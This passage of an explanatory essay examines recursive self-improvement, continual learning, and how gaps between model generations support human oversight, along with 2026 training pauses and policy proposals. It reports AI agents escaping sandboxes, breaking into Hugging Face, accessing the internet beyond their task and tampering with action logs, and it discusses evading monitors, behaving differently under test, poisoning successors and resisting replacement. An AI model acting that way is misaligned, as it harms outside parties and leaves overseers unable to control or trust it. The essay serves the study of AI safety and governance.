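At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals almost a year and a half of algorithmic progress, which is a lot for something a company can add to a finished model. But the figures come from particular benchmarks, and combining methods doesn't necessarily combine their full gains. Companies have also adopted many of these methods since 2023, so models in use today already have much of the benefit.

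Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might improve it somewhat, but he thinks this is very unlikely to lead to unlimited growth while the model inside stays the same. The harness experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since they raised scores by useful but limited amounts. PostTrainBench starts with models that have had no post-training. A leading model has already had a great deal and should have less left to gain, so the benchmark is weaker evidence of how far post-training can go.

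Another shortcut is to run the same model with less compute, so that the company can immediately run more copies. The extra copies can look for ways to reduce the compute further, so this loop needs no new training. Davidson says that these reductions, together with post-training, could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. But adding copies doesn't improve the ideas, and there must be a limit to how far a company can cut the compute a given network uses without making it worse.

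The company can also make training more efficient. Each new model would still need a training run, but the company could choose between shorter runs and better models. Suppose that training becomes eight times as efficient and the company used to train for 90 days. It could keep the 90 days and give its next model eight times as much effective training. It could train a model as good as the current one in about 11 days, though it would gain little from that. Or it could divide the benefit equally, with a run of about 32 days and 2.8 times as much effective training. Shortening the runs therefore makes each new model less of an improvement than it could have been.

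Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of these approaches can go. Used together, they would probably allow some progress between large training runs. A new model would arrive with a poorly adapted harness and plenty of room for post-training, so the company would make quick gains for a few weeks, then smaller ones until the next model arrived. In that case, the overall pace would still depend on the large runs, but the wait between them would slow progress less than Davidson's spreadsheet implies.

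### When retraining never stops

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional but detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes frequent retraining much further. In the story, a leading company never really finishes training its model Agent-2. Every day, the company updates the weights to a new version trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

Retraining a model every day on its own work might not count as continual learning by the strict definition, because the copies at work on any given day have fixed weights. But over a month the effect is very similar, because each day's work becomes training data that changes the next day's model. The difference between training successors and continual learning is then how often the weights change.

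Take the researcher who has spent six months on a failing project. If a company trains a new model every three months, the AI doing her job has to rely on notes for three months at a time. If the company updates the model every day, about 180 versions could work on the project in turn, each with the previous day's experience in its weights. Each version would have to rely on notes for only a day, and a day of research already fits into a model's context.

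Daily updates would not answer all of the critics' objections. One day on one project gives the training procedure very little to learn from, and the results of a large experiment may not arrive for weeks. The lessons would also be mixed with data from many other copies doing other jobs. Repeated updates could make the model forget older skills. Byrnes would doubt that this kind of training could put a really new concept into the weights, however often the company did it.

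Small updates are also a poor way to change the design of a network. A company could add a day's experience to an existing model overnight, but a very different architecture would probably need a long training run of its own. The company might therefore have one loop that takes a day and another that takes months. The daily loop would determine the speed of AI research if most of the remaining progress came from experience and practice, but if it came from new architectures, the company would still have to wait months for each one.

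## Whether the interval between generations keeps humans in control

A wait of several months between models slows recursive self-improvement, but it also gives people time to examine each model before it takes over any research. A system that learned continually would change while it worked, leaving no such gap. So the lack of continual learning, which critics see as the main weakness of today's models, may also make them easier to control.

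### What people can do between models

Without continual learning, a model's weights stay fixed after training, so a developer can test them for weeks and then deploy copies with the same weights. The developer can also give the old and new models the same tasks and see whether the new one cheats or ignores instructions more often. If it does, the developer can go back to the old model. A system that had spent a year learning on the job would be harder to roll back, because restoring last month's version would lose everything it had learned since.

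OpenAI withdrew a model in this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that it deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, a prototype for internal research, and restricted researchers' access to it.

Each new generation also needs somebody's permission. Model N may have excellent ideas for model N+1, but those ideas don't change N. To train N+1, a company has to set aside many chips for months, and its managers can refuse. This safeguard weakens as training runs get cheaper. PostTrainBench gave agents ten hours and one chip to improve a small model, and a company that allows hundreds of such runs a day isn't really deciding on each one.

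### A rule against continual learning

In his February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, Amodei said that millions of copies of a model meet a huge variety of situations, so many things can go wrong. But all the copies have the same weights, which he compared to dealing with the same person each time. He thought this had made alignment easier so far, and that continual learning would bring new problems. He suggested that one way to make AI safe might be not to give it continual learning, under something like a treaty in which countries agree to take one technical path and not another. He was sceptical that such treaties would work, but thought this one didn't "seem dead on arrival".

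Even with fixed weights, a model's behaviour is less constant than the comparison with a person implies. It can change when the model gets new tools or accumulates a year of notes. Still, a test result stays relevant for much longer if the weights don't change.

An inspector could easily check a simple version of the rule by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and comparing it with the fingerprint a month later. But this wouldn't reveal a second system running in another building, or a small set of extra weights that the company adds when the model runs. The rule would have to specify whether extra weights and memory files count. It would also have to deal with the company in *AI 2027*, which updates its model every night and could truthfully say that the weights are fixed all day. A workable rule would probably set a minimum time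 between updates and wouldn't need to define continual learning.

Whether companies would obey the rule depends on how useful continual learning is. If Amodei is right that AI doesn't need it, companies would lose little by following the rule, and it might last. If his critics are right, the first company to break the rule would gain a large advantage. Google and Anthropic are both already working on continual learning.

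### Why tests and reviews may miss a problem

A model can help build its successor long before its own release. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use new models internally first, so research could become largely automated without anyone outside knowing. They say that current reporting laws either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies have to report. Even a careful test just before release may therefore come after the model has spent months on research. A test for the risk of recursive self-improvement has to happen before the model first gets access to the company's code and training data.

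Even a well-timed test has a statistical limit. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, the most that a developer can say with 95 percent confidence is that its failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure might still fail in three of every 10,000 sessions. A company that ran a million research sessions a day could then have as many as 300 failures a day.

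That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Comparing it with its predecessor may not help either, because a new model that seems better behaved may only be better at recognising tests. A developer can make tests more realistic or check samples of the model's real work, but checking samples finds problems only after they have happened.

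Reviewing the work directly is also getting harder. Anthropic's engineers are merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so checking each line as carefully as before would take eight times as much reviewer time. Otherwise, each line gets less attention or AI has to do the reviewing.

OpenAI now relies heavily on AI for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The system adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors. It is cheap and far faster than human review, but Chan and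 colleagues say nobody has yet solved the problem of using AI reliably for oversight.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's defences that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

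### What the Hugging Face incident shows

A model can also do harm while the company is still training or testing it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training. It may therefore be quite capable before its developers have taught it to behave as they intend.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents went beyond their task and coordinated, getting onto the internet without permission, breaking into Hugging Face, obtaining private information and trying to tamper with the records of their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

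Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and didn't cover every training or evaluation job in which a model could use tools. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

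The incident is strong evidence against relying on checks before release. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so it would never have gone through a release test. The incident also shows that a model doesn't need to learn continually to cause serious trouble.

It is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement. The agents had a hacking task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they trained a successor or altered their own weights. It also doesn't show that people had permanently lost control, since OpenAI shut the prototype down.

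OpenAI also describes an evaluation that came closer to the work of building a successor. An internal model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to shrink the weight updates as training goes on. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their test environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment. Persistence is useful in a researcher, so companies can't simply train it away, and a system that automates AI research will probably be very persistent.

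### What a successor can inherit

If model N is misaligned and helps to train N+1, the misalignment may pass to the new model, even if no person or AI intends it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed one way this can happen in *Subliminal Learning*. They took two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and told the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained the student on them. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

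They repeated the experiment with a teacher that they had misaligned by training it on insecure code, and they also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 percent of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of lists of numbers.

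The teacher's numbers generally passed on its traits only if the teacher and the student came from the same original model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights, could pass traits to each other.

A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why the starting point matters. Let *v* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jv*. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJv, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

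v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer. If the two models start from different weights, the same *J* doesn't describe both, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers one small training step, but the experiments show that the effect can persist over many.

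The risk that a model will pass hidden traits to its successor through training data is greatest when the company saves time by giving the same pre-trained network new post-training, because the successor is then closely related to the model that produced its data. It may be impossible to detect these traits by inspecting the data. A successor trained from new random weights should be much less exposed. Slow, complete retraining is therefore safer in this respect than the shortcuts that would make the loop faster, though nobody has tested this over a long series of models.

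Training each model from fresh weights does not prevent the previous model from influencing it in more ordinary ways. Model N might write practice tasks that reward cheating, or misjudge which experiments worked. People could in principle find these faults, but they would have to search through an enormous amount of material.

Chan and colleagues also worry that a misaligned system could deliberately "poison" its successors. This would be harder than passing on a fault by accident, because the model would need an aim that lasted across sessions, a way to instill it in another network, and changes that reviewers didn't catch. Its copies start each session without shared memories, though their identical weights may lead them to act alike without a plan. Instilling a particular aim is also the alignment problem, which people haven't solved. But sabotage is easier than precise control, because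 a model could weaken its successor's safety training without knowing what aims would result.

None of the 2026 incidents described here involved a model corrupting its successor on purpose. The closest example is the PostTrainBench agent that broke a rule about training data, probably because it had forgotten the rule.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

A misaligned AI might have its own reasons not to build a successor. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if powerful AI threatens people because its aims may differ from theirs, a more powerful AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reason. He writes about an AI's fears and wishes, but says his argument requires only that the system acts as if it had them.

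Salib argues that the first AI might fail to give the second its own goal, because training often produces an aim that only resembles the intended one. In one experiment, an AI was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, but it learned to value the keys. It had trained in places with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a place with more keys than chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though the extra keys were useless.

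Salib imagines this happening twice in a row. People train an AI to make paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then uses the same reward to train a better system, but that system discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The new system is better at making paper clips, but it is also a powerful rival to the first AI for the metal. The first AI couldn't easily have copied its real aim into the successor, because that aim is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

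Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning what it builds. Salib thinks AI will probably gain them in that order, because recognising the risk takes less skill than AI research, and alignment is harder than either. The AI would then stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, and people might solve it first. If the AI learned to align what it builds earlier, it could improve itself without this risk, but alignment would then have proved easier than expected, which would help people too.

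The argument is strongest when improvement means training a new model. An AI keeps its weights when it rewrites its harness, and it keeps most of its old network after a little post-training. A successor trained from random weights keeps none of it, and the company will probably switch off the old model to free the chips. On the Alignment Forum, petersalib says that an AI that modifies itself takes the same kind of risk, since the new version may have different goals and wouldn't want to change back. That seems right, but the risk is surely larger when nothing of the original remains.

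The most practical of several good replies comes from the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, which argues that if AI systems become able to improve AI, companies will have them do it anyway. To avoid this, an AI would have to refuse or secretly do bad work. A company that noticed could retrain it or use a more obedient model, so the systems that end up doing the research may be the ones that don't mind being replaced.

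Some improvements would also carry little risk for the AI, such as making its own program run faster or getting more chips. Salib grants that better hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he thinks running much faster might change an AI's priorities. He doubts that making copies would be safe, because an AI that cares about its *own* output would be creating competitors. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* expects that an AI might well postpone building something far smarter than itself, yet still overtake people in every ability it could gain safely.

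*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view to Salib's. It makes the standard argument that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that intelligence is useful in this way, but argues that the benefit may go to a different agent from the one making the improvement. Reasoning about ideal agents can't settle the disagreement, because today's language models may not have stable long-term goals.

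Even if Salib is right, an AI that resists its successor would not necessarily leave humans in control. He suggests that such systems might sabotage human research to prevent people from building more powerful AI. This could prevent superintelligence, but people would already have lost control over whether to replace their AI. Salib also says that people could still improve AI to superhuman levels themselves, with help from AI that has little awareness of its own goals. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would start recursive self-improvement on its own, but only a weak reason to expect a company's research programme to stop.

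### The pauses of 2026

People interrupted the process several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

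OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown ways to escape. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

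By contrast, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

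| Company | What stopped | Length of the pause | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
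| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed until January 2027 |

These pauses show that the leaders of an AI company can still stop a training run. OpenAI's September pause is the better evidence, because the company stopped both training its leading models and using them internally. Anthropic delayed the large run but let smaller-scale research continue. Its next training run may therefore start later but with more improvements ready, which would make up for part of the delay.

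But all the pauses were short compared with a training run of three months or more, and the companies themselves decided when to start and stop. They also kept releasing models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced its delay. The pauses also don't show whether people could stop a system that resisted being paused, since nobody has reported that these models did.

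Governments have restricted released models more than research. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order can restrict who uses a model while the company continues its research on the successor.

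Competitors have little reason to wait. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. He did so just as two other leading companies were calling for limits on the process, though he was probably using the broad definition, in which people still do much of the work.

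### Waiting periods

Of the proposals, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addresses the gap between generations most directly. It suggests a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to improve the next one. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic has begun with a voluntary trial of 14 days, during which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on the capabilities of future models.

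A fixed wait between generations slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a generation takes 180 days. A 14-day wait makes it 8 percent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 50 percent longer. If AI shortened the generation to 30 days, the 90-day wait would quadruple it to 120 days.

The wait also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth by any fixed date. More usefully, it limits how many generations fit into a year. The table assumes that research and training take no time and that ability doubles each generation.

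| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Growth in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

No company could complete 26 generations a year today, so the current trial slows progress only slightly. A 90-day wait would seriously limit progress if AI ever made the other steps very fast.

The old model can keep working while the new one waits, so research doesn't stop. A company could also get around the waiting rule by improving the old model's harness, or by making many small updates and claiming that none produced a new leading model. The wait also doesn't limit how much each new model improves on the last. Its main benefit is time to test the new model, which helps little if the tests don't work.

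### Reports, limits and safety cases

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to file standard reports on automated AI research. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how long training runs and experiments take, how the company decides to give a model wider internal use, and incidents inside the company. Generation times would be simple to add, because a regulator would need only the dates when each model started doing research and when its successor took over. If the interval fell from nine months to four and then two, regulators would have an early warning that doesn't depend on any benchmark. This measure could miss an acceleration that came from larger improvements in each generation, so companies would also have to report how much each model improved.

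Another option is to limit how much AI's capabilities can increase in a given period. Ord mentions monthly speed limits, along with compulsory pauses when AI reaches particular levels. The details would matter a great deal. A limit that averaged 10 percent a month would allow

1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77

times the original ability after six months. A company that trained one model every six months could use the whole allowance at once, and the world would face a 77 percent jump on a single day. To prevent that, the law would also have to limit the gain from each generation. It would need a measure of ability that companies couldn't manipulate, and current benchmarks quickly become too easy or disagree with one another.

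Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI prefer a moving limit on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Society would set the limit, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Business Standard, they reason that even an obedient AI could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions. But a single limit may not work, because AI can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

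A *safety case* avoids some of this difficulty because it covers only one system in one setting. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power already use safety cases. Before a large training run, the company would have to explain how it will contain the model, what could go wrong, and what result would make it stop. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and from tests of the containment. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment before starting its largest one. A company would therefore need to update its safety case at several points during the run, as the model gained abilities that the smaller models lacked.

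In a related proposal, Amodei's essay sets out five principles for a US law that would make companies assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Other evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which might help them notice problems a formal test would miss. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

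Some critics think this is far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that the standards it hopes they will copy are still "woefully inadequate".

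Chan and colleagues warn that strong rules, if badly designed, could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours. They still think governments should prepare such powers in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

A company that voluntarily delays using its new models can lose its lead to rivals that don't. If it is three months ahead of its closest rival and waits 90 days before using each new model, it could lose its whole lead in one generation. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose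 out.

Amodei argues that only a law can make all of them comply. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. A US law also wouldn't bind companies in other countries. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement before they need one.
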